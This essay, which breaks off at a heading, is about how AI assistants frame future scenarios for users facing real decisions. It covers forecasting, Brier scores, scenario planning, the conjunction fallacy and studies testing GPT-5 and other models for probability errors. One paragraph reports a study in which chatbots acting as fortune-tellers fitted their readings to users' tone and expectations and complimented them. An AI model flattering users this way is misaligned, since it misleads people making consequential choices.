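# How an AI assistant should construct future scenarios for users making real decisions

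## What does someone want when they ask an assistant about the future?

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini whether a career change will work out, how a move abroad might go, or what a new policy would do to a town. The assistant often describes one or more possible futures, and the person may then sign a contract, resign or vote based on that description. Two older crafts deal with the same problem. Scenario planners write accounts of several futures so that an organisation can prepare for them. Forecasters put probabilities on events and check afterwards how accurate they were.

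A scenario describes one way the future could go, to help someone think or decide. A forecast states how probable a defined event is by a given date. "There is a 70% chance that the Bank of England cuts its main interest rate by 30 June" is a forecast, and on 1 July anyone can check whether the cut happened. A page about how a family copes with three more years of high rates is a scenario, and nobody can mark it right or wrong on a set date in the same way. When an answer presents several mutually exclusive futures, each one is a branch.

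Careful forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. For someone opening a café, it might be the share of similar cafés still trading after three years. The rate depends a lot on which cases are counted as comparable, such as all cafés or only those in towns of a similar size, so two sensible people can start from different numbers.

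A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event with a 70% probability still fails to happen three times in ten. Forecasters are well calibrated if, over many forecasts, events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, if they give a 70% probability to each of a hundred events, about seventy should happen. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, summarizes a forecasting record in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better.

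Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a rate cut that happens, 70% to a job offer that comes and 60% to a rent rise that never does. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, which average about 0.15. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Some studies use Brier's original formula, which adds the squared gaps for the event and for its absence and so doubles both scores. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which version each one uses.

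### Four requests that sound alike

A nurse in Leeds has a job offer from a hospital in Bristol and a two-year lease to sign by Friday. In one evening she might send an assistant four questions or requests about the future.

A user who is wondering whether to buy a flat asks, "Will the Bank of England cut rates by June?" A cut would probably make a mortgage cheaper. She wants a probability, so a good reply gives a number and the reason for it. Three paragraphs on how life might feel under high and low rates wouldn't answer her question.

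A nurse who asks "What could happen if I move to Bristol?" wants a range of possibilities. Her question doesn't define an event whose probability the assistant could estimate. Her new ward might be short of staff, her partner might be unable to transfer, she might take a year to make friends, or she might be promoted early. The most useful possibility may be an unlikely one that she hadn't thought of.

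Forecasts and branches can both inform the answer to "Should I sign the lease?", but they don't settle it. Two nurses given the same odds could reasonably decide differently because one has six months of savings and the other has none, or because one hates moving house. The assistant may have to ask about these circumstances and preferences before recommending anything. It may also notice that the user could ask the landlord for a break clause instead of signing the lease as it stands or walking away.

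A user who asks an assistant to "write me a page about my first winter in Bristol" wants a story about one future, with rain and a kitchen and a neighbour's name in it, and percentages would spoil it. If she asks "should I sign?" and the assistant sends the same page, it works as advocacy, because it is concrete and easy to picture but gives her no evidence about how the move will go. Adding details cannot make the story more likely, since by the conjunction rule two events together can never be more probable than either one alone.

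People use stories about the future when they make decisions. Participants in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) had consulted chatbots as fortune-tellers when deciding whether to resign or continue their studies. Seventeen noticed that the model often fitted its reading to their tone and expectations, by complimenting them or predicting early setbacks that would soon reverse. The readings seem to have had a modest effect on what they did. Most stressed that they relied mainly on their own judgement, finances and families, and many found the readings too vague to act on.

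Some people who ask an assistant about a personal decision want options, and others want a verdict. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorted prompts on personal matters by what the user wanted from the model. "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" asks the model to decide, while "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" leaves the choice with the user. Among prompts about choosing an action, 44% asked the model to decide in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 45% did in ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. These figures exclude predictions, which the paper groups with moral judgements. An assistant that always recommends, or never does, would misread roughly half of these requests. The split is approximate because a language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with each of two human annotators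 a little over 70% of the time.

The wording of a question often doesn't show which kind of request someone is making. One test prompt in Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) comes from a product manager who feels an "itch" to do something else, perhaps start a company, and wants to know the options. The note suggests that the assistant sketch a few directions and then ask what lies behind the itch. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often responded to the exercise's high-stakes prompts with detailed analysis before they had enough context to make it useful. One person did this exploratory work over a couple of days with a handful of prompts. The note's rule of thumb is that the assistant should ask questions when it has little context, and give a recommendation when the user wants one and has supplied enough information.

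### How often people bring decisions to assistants

The most direct count is in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic, which develops Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of this group, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The count leaves out requests for objective information, so it would exclude the nurse's question about interest rates, even though her decision about the lease may depend on the answer.

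Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, one of three outside groups that Anthropic (2026) allowed to study its usage data, reports a much larger figure. It found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of Claude conversations from April and May 2026, most often when they wanted professional guidance on legal or financial questions. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* gives the exact share as 56%, with 12% in the high-stakes class, but counts only conversations that contained an actionable task. Drafting a contract counts as consequential here whether or not the user is still deciding anything. The share of conversations that feed a real decision is probably between 6% and 56%, but neither study was designed to measure it.

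Other companies' categories are even looser. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, and "asking" is the largest category of use outside work, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's global usage report defines asking as seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions, which covers both finding a recipe and deciding whether to resign. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Microsoft's *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025. Microsoft AI's summary, also titled *It's About Time* (2025), describes a clear rise in people seeking advice, including about life decisions.

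Heavy users consult chatbots about personal decisions more often. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, 45% of 121 participants asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. The participants were not typical of the public, since 87% used chatbots for some purpose at least a few times a week.

What these users ask for may also be changing. Cheng and colleagues recruited 52 regular users who let a program label their chat histories, about 140,000 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. When a given user asked a personal question, the odds that they wanted the model to decide rose by about 24% a year, while the odds that they asked for options or consequences fell by about 19% a year. All 52 already used assistants for personal matters, so the trend may not hold for everyone.

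### Scenario planners and forecasters

Scenario planning grew out of preparation for nuclear war. Generals had no experience of such a war, as the futures magazine Farsight recounts, so the work fell to theorists willing to think through how one might go. One of them was Herman Kahn, who joined the RAND Corporation, the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) made him publicly known, and by the time *Thinking About the Unthinkable* came out in 1962 he had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*. The technique soon spread to business. *Scenario planning*, published by the research institute SRI, describes SRI as among the first to formalise it for companies and governments, and lists Royal Dutch Shell, ARCO and DuPont among the users.

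Shell became the famous case of planning with scenarios. Wack (1985) wrote in *Scenarios* that planning from forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that from the early 1970s the errors became more frequent and were sometimes enormous. Pierre Wack had run planning at Shell's French company, and he and Ted Newland came to define scenario planning at the parent group, according to a history in Harvard Business Review (2013). Senior executives had the first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971, about two years before the oil shock of autumn 1973, according to the copy of that history that Salzburg Global circulates. In Polytechnique Insights' reconstruction, the planners reasoned that the Gulf states were becoming the most influential suppliers, so price and availability would depend on those states' political choices as well as on reserves and drilling.

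Wack wanted to change the picture of the world from which managers reasoned, not to predict events, so he did not regard this as a successful prediction. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) says scenarios are not "projections, predictions, or preferences". Oil at $20 or at $40 a barrel is only a pair of forecasts based on different assumptions. strategy+business is less careful, crediting the method with alerting Shell's directors to the crisis of 1973, the price shock of 1979, the collapse of the oil market in 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. That list leaves out the futures that Shell's planners described and that never came, so it cannot show how good their foresight was. Practitioners still disagree about whether a scenario should be given a probability at all.

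For almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political and economic experts to make forecasts by dividing ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* summarises the results, which Tetlock published in 2005. The experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years in their field, beat Berkeley undergraduates but barely beat a rule that gives each outcome a one-third chance. Their accuracy did not depend on years of experience or on whether they were forecasting within their own specialty.

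People who drew on many small and sometimes conflicting ideas ("foxes") did better than people who applied one big idea to everything ("hedgehogs"). Foxes were better calibrated and better at discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what does not. When events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory prescribes, and hedgehogs 19%. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, used the method in a forecasting tournament with Brier scores, and a team of volunteers that Tetlock helped to lead won it.

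Most professionals who build scenarios do not keep score like this. A foresight practitioner builds scenarios with organisations or governments to inform their plans. A regional hospital, for example, might hire one before it commits to a new wing. The practitioner agrees with the board what the decision is and how far ahead to look, say fifteen years, then interviews staff and some outsiders, partly to find out what people at the hospital take for granted. The team lists the forces at work and separates what is nearly certain (the local population is ageing) from what is open (whether most surgery will still need a bed). It then writes three or four scenarios around the open questions that matter most. The board spends a day working through how the planned wing would fare in each. The wing might be half empty in one and far too small in another. The board looks for a version of the plan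 that would work in most of the scenarios, and picks some signposts, which are observable events with dates that show which scenario is coming about.

*The Value of Strategic Foresight* (National Academy of Public Administration, 2016) attributes the benefits of foresight as much to the social process as to the analysis. It also describes those benefits as indirect and hard to measure, and reports that even at Shell, advocates of foresight sometimes struggled to explain them to management. The nurse with a lease to sign on Friday has no board or workshop to think it through with, only the text the assistant gives her. Four behaviours affect whether that text helps. The assistant should not let a scenario seem likely just because it is vivid. It should include mixed-value branches, which are futures that are good in some respects or for some people and bad in others. It should state its assumptions,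 especially any key assumption, meaning one that would change what the user should do if it were false. And it should distinguish how likely a scenario is from how useful it is, so that she can prepare for an unlikely future without mistaking it for a prediction.

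## Why do detailed stories about the future seem more likely than they are?

Suppose the assistant answers the nurse with a story. Her new ward in Bristol is well staffed. Her partner gets a transfer within six months, and with two salaries they save a deposit. She becomes a ward sister in her second year, and when the lease ends they buy a flat nearby. Each step seems reasonable after the one before it, so the whole story seems reasonable too. But to find out how likely the whole story is, she has to multiply together the probability of each step given the steps before it.

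Write P(A) for the probability of an event A, and P(B | A) for the probability of B if A happens, which mathematicians call a conditional probability. The probability that both happen is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(B | A) is never more than 1, so the product is never more than P(A). This is why the conjunction rule holds, whether or not A makes B more likely. A longer story adds one factor per step, each conditional on everything that came before:

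P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), and so on.

If each of the nurse's five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%.

Each step's probability should assume that the earlier steps have happened. Her partner's transfer might be only 60% likely taken alone, but 80% likely if the hospital is hiring well enough to staff her ward. Multiplying the stand-alone figures, as if the steps were unrelated, would make a coherent story look less likely than it is. Details also differ in how much they lower the story's probability. At 95% a step, the same five steps would together be 77% likely, and a detail that is almost certain given the rest barely lowers the total.

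The other 67% is hard to see because it is spread across five different failures. The plan has a 20% chance of failing at the first step, a 16% chance of getting past the first and failing at the second, and chances of about 13%, 10% and 8% of failing at each of the later steps. Success, at 33%, is more likely than any one of these failures. An assistant could truthfully tell the nurse that it is the most likely of the six futures, and she would still be wrong to count on it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) warned in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that judging probability by means of scenarios favours a plan's success through a series of likely steps over its failure, which can come about in many unlikely ways.

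### What a detail adds

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied the shortcuts people use to judge probabilities. In their best-known problem, 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia read about Linda, an imaginary woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then chose which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. The second statement cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

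Tversky and Kahneman attributed the fallacy to representativeness. People judge how probable an outcome is by how well it fits the picture they have in mind. "Bank teller" fits Linda badly, and adding "feminist" improves the fit. When the researchers removed the character sketch and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the combination as less likely than either of its parts. Another 58 students read an argument for each answer. One was that some bank tellers are not feminists, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. Even with the error explained to them, 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

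Stories about the future usually persuade through cause and effect more than through resemblance, and Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of causes too. They told students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random from the men of British Columbia, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of 115 students, 58% mistakenly chose the longer statement. In another version, the longer statement combined Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, Mr G. Each fact was as likely as before, but the age no longer explained the heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

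Adding a motive also makes an event seem more likely. Students read about a Mr P., a mild and secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked several things that a police investigation might conclude. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The second version covers fewer cases because it excludes revenge, self-defence and every other reason for the killing, but it gives the motive that the first version leaves out.

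A detail can make a story more believable while making it less probable. It gives the reader a reason for what happens, or something to picture. It also rules out some of the futures in which the story could have come true, and the reader doesn't notice because the story doesn't mention them. In the nurse's story, "with two salaries they save a deposit" explains how they come to buy the flat, but it also rules out every future in which they buy it with help from her parents.

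### A conference of forecasters

Experience with forecasting gives only limited protection against overrating detailed stories. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that same suspension of relations in 1983.

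The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating. The forecasters rated the narrower event more than three times as likely as the broader one that contains it. A second pair of questions gave a smaller gap: 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption, and 0.36% for the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this gap was smaller because a fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise.

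The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that, because each forecaster saw only one version, nobody in the first group could have taken the question to mean a suspension without an invasion. For the same reason, no forecaster contradicted themselves. Perhaps the first group had not thought of Poland, and the second had learned something from the question. Even so, the two averages cannot both be right. Either the first group put the suspension too low or the second put the combination too high, and a clause that the experimenters had added caused the difference.

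### Listing the ways it could happen

A description can also become more detailed without becoming narrower. "She regrets the move" covers the same futures as "she regrets the move because the ward is short of staff, or because her partner can't transfer, or because she misses her friends, or for some other reason." The two should therefore be equally likely, but people tend to judge the longer one more likely.

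Tversky and Derek Koehler set out an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. It starts from the idea that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging, and the judged probability of A as against B is A's share of the total:

judged P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

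The theory then assumes that unpacking a description can add support but does not reduce it. Suppose the nurse's support for regretting the move is 2 and her support for not regretting it is 8, so she puts the probability of regret at 20%. Someone then lists reasons she might regret it, without telling her anything new about Bristol. She gives 1.5 to the staffing, 1 to her partner's job, 1 to her friends and 0.5 to everything else. Her support for regret is now 4, which raises the probability to 4 ÷ (4 + 8), or 33%.

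Part of the reason is that specific things are easier to think of than general ones. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a minute to write down seven-letter words that fit a pattern. Students averaged 6.4 words when the words had to end in "-ing" and 2.9 when the sixth letter had to be "n", even though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Other students estimated how many words of each kind four pages of a novel would contain, and their median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7. Naming a cause makes a future event easier to think of, just as the "-ing" ending makes words easier to think of. Half of a group of 245 students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

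Unpacking can improve an estimate. If the nurse had never considered that her partner might fail to get a transfer, 33% may be nearer the truth than 20%, though she can't use support theory to decide which figure is better. But if she unpacks both sides and rates every item separately, her ratings can add up to more than 100%. That would be a clear error, because the probabilities of futures that exclude one another can't total more than 100%.

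### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

Scenario consultants offer their exercises as a cure for overconfidence, because people who have imagined several futures should be less sure of any one of them. Philip Tetlock tested this with some of the experts from his long study of forecasting. He had them work through detailed scenarios about the Japanese economy and the possible disintegration of Canada.

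The Canadian exercise split a simple question, whether the country would break up, into many smaller ones. According to Collins, these combined separatist parties' election results, the outcome of a referendum, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony, and the experts gave each combination a probability. Their probabilities had added up to 100% for the simple question, but for the combinations they added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes.

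According to Econlib, which quotes Tetlock's book on the study, the exercise also led people to raise their probabilities for events that never happened. Foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. Tetlock's explanation is that vivid scenes and believable plots make it increasingly hard to keep other possibilities in mind. Foxes usually benefit from taking many considerations seriously, but here the habit led them to take more of the scenarios seriously, and specialists presumably had the most material from which to build each story. Hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed the odd scenarios.

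Scaling the numbers down until they added up to 100% did not return the foxes in Tetlock's exercise to their original estimates, and Collins reports that their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. In a hypothetical case, a forecaster begins with 20% for a break-up of Canada and 80% for a united Canada. After the exercise, her break-up branches total 90% and her branches for a united Canada total 110%. Dividing everything by two restores the sum to 100%, but a break-up now stands at 45%, because the smaller probability had more room to grow and rescaling only partly reverses that growth.

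The 158% totals are stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy, because they are wrong whatever happened later. The loss of accuracy was found on only two topics, one of which was Canada, and Canada stayed together. An exercise that makes people take dramatic change more seriously will look bad if no such change follows, but this one would have looked wise if Quebec had left.

### When scenario training helped

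A much larger test gave a more encouraging result. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported experiments from the first two years of the IARPA tournament, in which Tetlock was one of the researchers. In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training took about 45 minutes. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see how others' forecasts were distributed, and some worked in teams. They forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and could update their answers until a question closed. The first year's scores covered 85 questions.

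Forecasters with probability training were the most accurate, followed by those with scenario training and then those with no training. The table gives average Brier scores, grouped by when the forecast was made, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used the doubled version of the score, in which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives 0.50.

| Forecasters, by training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
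|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: none | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone: scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone: probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Seeing others' forecasts: none | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Seeing others' forecasts: scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Seeing others' forecasts: probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In teams: none | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams: scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
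| In teams: probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The gains from scenario training are modest. They are clearest in the first week of a question and almost vanish by the middle weeks. Imagining more possibilities may help most when there is little news to go on, but the pattern is only suggestive because the researchers tested the three kinds of training together in each period. In the second year, they kept the probability training and dropped the scenario training.

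The volunteers' training probably explains much of why working through scenarios helped them but harmed Tetlock's experts. Like the Canadian exercise, the training encouraged them to generate new futures and entertain more possibilities. But it also taught them to use decision trees, and warned them against predicting too much change, building incoherent scenarios and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. The Canadian exercise had produced that last error. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, the training also covered exploring assumptions, identifying drivers and considering the best and worst cases.

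The tasks also differed. Tetlock's experts had to assign a probability to every branch of an elaborate scenario tree, while the volunteers had to give one probability for a defined event and could use as much or as little scenario-building as they liked. The volunteers also saw their Brier scores, so they could see those scores get worse if they habitually overrated exciting outcomes.

Neither study shows which part of the training mattered. The scenario training combined imagining futures with warnings, and nobody tested the imaginative part alone. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of the tournament's four years, but it also left the question of which parts helped most to future work. The best-supported reading is that people can imagine several futures without losing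 accuracy if they also check that the probabilities add up. Base rates seem to help more, because looking for comparable past cases was central to the probability training, which did better in nearly every row of the table.

### Do people just misread the question?

Many psychologists and linguists have objected that the people in these experiments may not be making an error. In ordinary conversation, someone who offers a choice between "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist" seems to mean that the first is a bank teller who isn't a feminist. If people read the question that way, the popular answer is sensible.

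Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated the objection that people hear "Linda is a bank teller" as meaning that she is not a feminist. They asked 119 new students to rate the likelihood of each statement from 1 to 9 instead of choosing between them, so that the students had less reason to hear a contrast, and 82% still rated the combination higher. When they reworded the short statement to make clear that Linda might or might not be a feminist, 57% of 75 students still judged the combination more likely. Their best evidence comes from practising doctors, who ranked how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have various symptoms. In problems of this kind, doctors ranked an unlikely symptom and a typical one together above the unlikely symptom alone 91% of the time. For example, they ranked partial paralysis with shortness of breath above partial paralysis. The researchers later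 asked 62 of the doctors whether they had assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

Another version of the objection is that "and" sometimes means "or", as when a shop invites "friends and family" to a sale. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that this ambiguity had produced the earlier results, and that the effect would disappear if people judged frequencies (how many out of 100 women like Linda?) instead of probabilities. Kahneman disagreed. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the experiments they agreed on to settle the dispute, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Asking for frequencies did not remove the effect by itself, but the effect disappeared when the experimenters also took out the unrelated filler statements and used Hertwig's clearer wordings, such as "bank tellers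 who are feminists". Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the findings differently.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) supported Kahneman's main point in a replication with 1,032 people, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the effect again for Linda, and no sign that the ambiguity of "and" explained it, but they found no effect for a second character, James. Whether people commit the fallacy evidently depends on the story, so a rate like 85% applies to the Linda problem, not human judgement in general. Tversky and Kahneman themselves said they had built their problems to produce errors.

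A third suggestion is that people hear "probable" as a request for the most informative answer. If a friend asks what Linda is up to these days, "she's a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" is a better reply than "she's a bank teller". Similarly, a forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is more useful than one that it will be between 3% and 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. This account has trouble explaining why many people still choose the more detailed statement when money is at stake. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the combination, a smaller share than when no bet was involved.

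They also ran a bet whose wording didn't include "probable" or "and". Students saw a die with four green faces and two red ones, and chose a sequence of colours that would win them $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls. One choice was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does too, but it has more green, so it looks more typical of the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer one.

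Hertwig was right that the format matters, and Tversky and Kahneman had already found this with the health survey. When they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second question the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 participants fit each description, 25% did. The share fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55 before estimating how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Counting people makes it easy to see that the men in the second question are also included in the first.

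All these remedies, like training in statistics, help people who can see both the short statement and the long one. Only 36% of 64 graduate students with several statistics courses made the error when they rated both of Linda's statements in a plain side-by-side test. But when each person saw only one version, doctoral students in decision science ranked the combination just as high as beginners did. Whether or not an assistant makes the same error itself, someone who asks it about a move to Bristol usually gets only one story, with no shorter version to show how much more likely the details make it seem.

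## Do language models overrate detailed stories too?

An assistant can mishandle a detailed story in two ways. If the nurse asks how likely it is that her partner gets a transfer and they also buy a flat, the assistant might give a higher figure than it would for the flat alone. Or it might answer that question correctly but, when she asks what could happen if she moves, write a page in which everything works out, without any hint that each added step makes the whole story less likely. Researchers can test for the first mistake fairly easily by comparing the two figures. The second is harder to test for because most stories don't include a probability.

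Two studies from 2026 tested how models judge combinations, and their results look very different. Two older studies compared the forecasts models give when asked directly with those they give inside a story. The older studies come closer to what an assistant does when it writes a scenario, but they check only the answer stated in the story, not the impression the story leaves.

### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

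Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked people to assign probabilities to 78 statements about which states Donald Trump and Joe Biden would win. Six were about a single state, such as Biden winning Ohio. The others combined results from two states: both would happen, at least one would, or one would happen given the other. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (2026). In each of 553 sessions, they told the model to answer as a person with the same age, gender, education and home state as one of the original participants. This produced 43,134 estimates, of which 13,272 were for two results both happening.

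| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated "both" above at least one of its parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Rated "both" above each of its parts | about 22% | about 0.1% |
| Rated "at least one" below one or both of its parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Trump's and Biden's chances in one state: average distance from 100% | 25 points | less than 0.01 points |
| All four ways two states could go: average distance from 100% | 125 points | 0.1 points |

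GPT-5 committed the conjunction fallacy about a third as often as people did, and it almost never rated a pair of results as more likely than each result on its own. Two states can go four ways (Trump takes both, Biden takes both, or they split them in one of two ways), so the four probabilities should total 100%. GPT-5's did, but people's typically totaled more than 200%, a larger excess than Tetlock's experts produced when they divided Canada's possible futures into separate scenarios.

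The 18.8% probably overstates how badly GPT-5 did, because it counts every excess, however small, and most of GPT-5's were small. On average, the model gave Trump about a 91% chance of winning Missouri and a 68% chance of winning Ohio. His chance of winning both can't exceed 68%, but it should be close to that, because Missouri is more Republican and he would be very unlikely to win Ohio but lose Missouri. An answer of 69% for both states would have counted as a fallacy, just as 90% would.

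The model's errors on "both" and "at least one" went together almost perfectly across sessions, with a correlation of 0.97, against 0.03 in people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism lies behind both errors, though they warn that the low error rates could have produced the correlation. Simple arithmetic may be enough to explain it. Probabilities obey the rule

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

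Suppose the model puts Missouri at 91%, Ohio at 68% and both at 70%, which is 2 points too high. If it then applies the addition rule, that overestimate causes a second error, because it will put "at least one" at 91 + 68 − 70 = 89%, which is 2 points below its figure for Missouri alone.

The researchers tried to make the test resemble the human one, which limits how far the results apply to ordinary use. They told GPT-5, like the human participants, to give its first impression, and they let it see only its opening instructions and the last seven questions and answers. The single-state questions came first, so the model judged most of the pairs without seeing its earlier figures. An assistant in an ordinary chat can usually reread what it has written. Both restrictions seem more likely to have added errors than removed them, but the researchers did not vary either one.

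GPT-5 was also trained on text written after the election, which could have made its estimates more coherent by leaving little uncertainty about who won. But it didn't simply repeat the results, since it rated Trump the likely winner in Georgia, where Biden won. The researchers also ran 100 sessions about the 2028 election with an unnamed Democrat and an unnamed Republican. The share of fallacies fell to 12.9%, so having seen the outcome does not explain the good performance.

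A more serious limit for scenarios is that the election questions contain no story. "Trump wins Ohio and Missouri" has no character sketch like Linda's and no motive like Mr P.'s. Those details raised people's error rates, but the election task can't show whether they would raise GPT-5's.

### A famous puzzle, rewritten

Earlier models did worse on problems with a story in them. Suri and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 made conjunction errors and showed other human biases. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT fell much less often for trick questions that had fooled earlier models. In their review of this work, Imannezhad and colleagues say that GPT-4 makes fewer conjunction errors than its predecessors, but that this might reflect either real competence or only the avoidance of particular traps. The Linda problem is one of the best known in psychology, so models' training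 text probably contains many copies of it with the answer.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that makes quick decisions for other software, on a familiar version of the problem and a rewritten one. Jev receives a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. In both versions, it had to say whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. The researchers asked each version 500 times, half with the options in reverse order.

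Jev was right all 500 times on the original and wrong all 500 times on the rewritten version. It was also confident when it was wrong, giving the correct option a probability of only 2 to 3%.

Asking the same question 500 times mostly shows how consistent a model is, so this contrast is based on just two questions. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more, varying the subject, the wording, the language and the plausibility of the added detail. Jev got 54% of the 15,000 answers wrong, slightly worse than tossing a coin. It was always right on eleven of the questions, always wrong on nine and inconsistent on the other ten. It chose correctly 40% of the time when the combination came first in the list and 52% when it came second. On two questions, swapping the order changed its answers from always wrong to always right.

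We would expect this pattern if Jev recognised the famous puzzle without having learned the rule behind it. The researchers say they have not shown this, and some of their other results count against simple memorisation. They also rewrote three verbal trick questions (one was about overtaking someone in a cycling race), and Jev answered all three correctly every time. Whatever the cause, a correct answer to the Linda problem is very little evidence that a model will apply the conjunction rule to someone's plans for Bristol. A useful test needs many new questions, with the options in both orders.

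Irrelevant details also affected Jev's judgments. The researchers asked it to sentence a shoplifter after mentioning the total of two dice. Its answers implied an average sentence of 6.3 months when the total was 2 and 6.8 months when it was 12.

Jev's error rate is a poor guide to how ChatGPT or Claude would do, because Jev has to answer immediately. In the election test, GPT-5 could reason before each answer, even though its instructions were to give a first impression. That may explain some of the difference between the two models, but their tasks also differed: GPT-5 gave percentages about states, while Jev chose between two descriptions of a person. A fair comparison would test both models on the same new stories.

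### Forecasts inside a story

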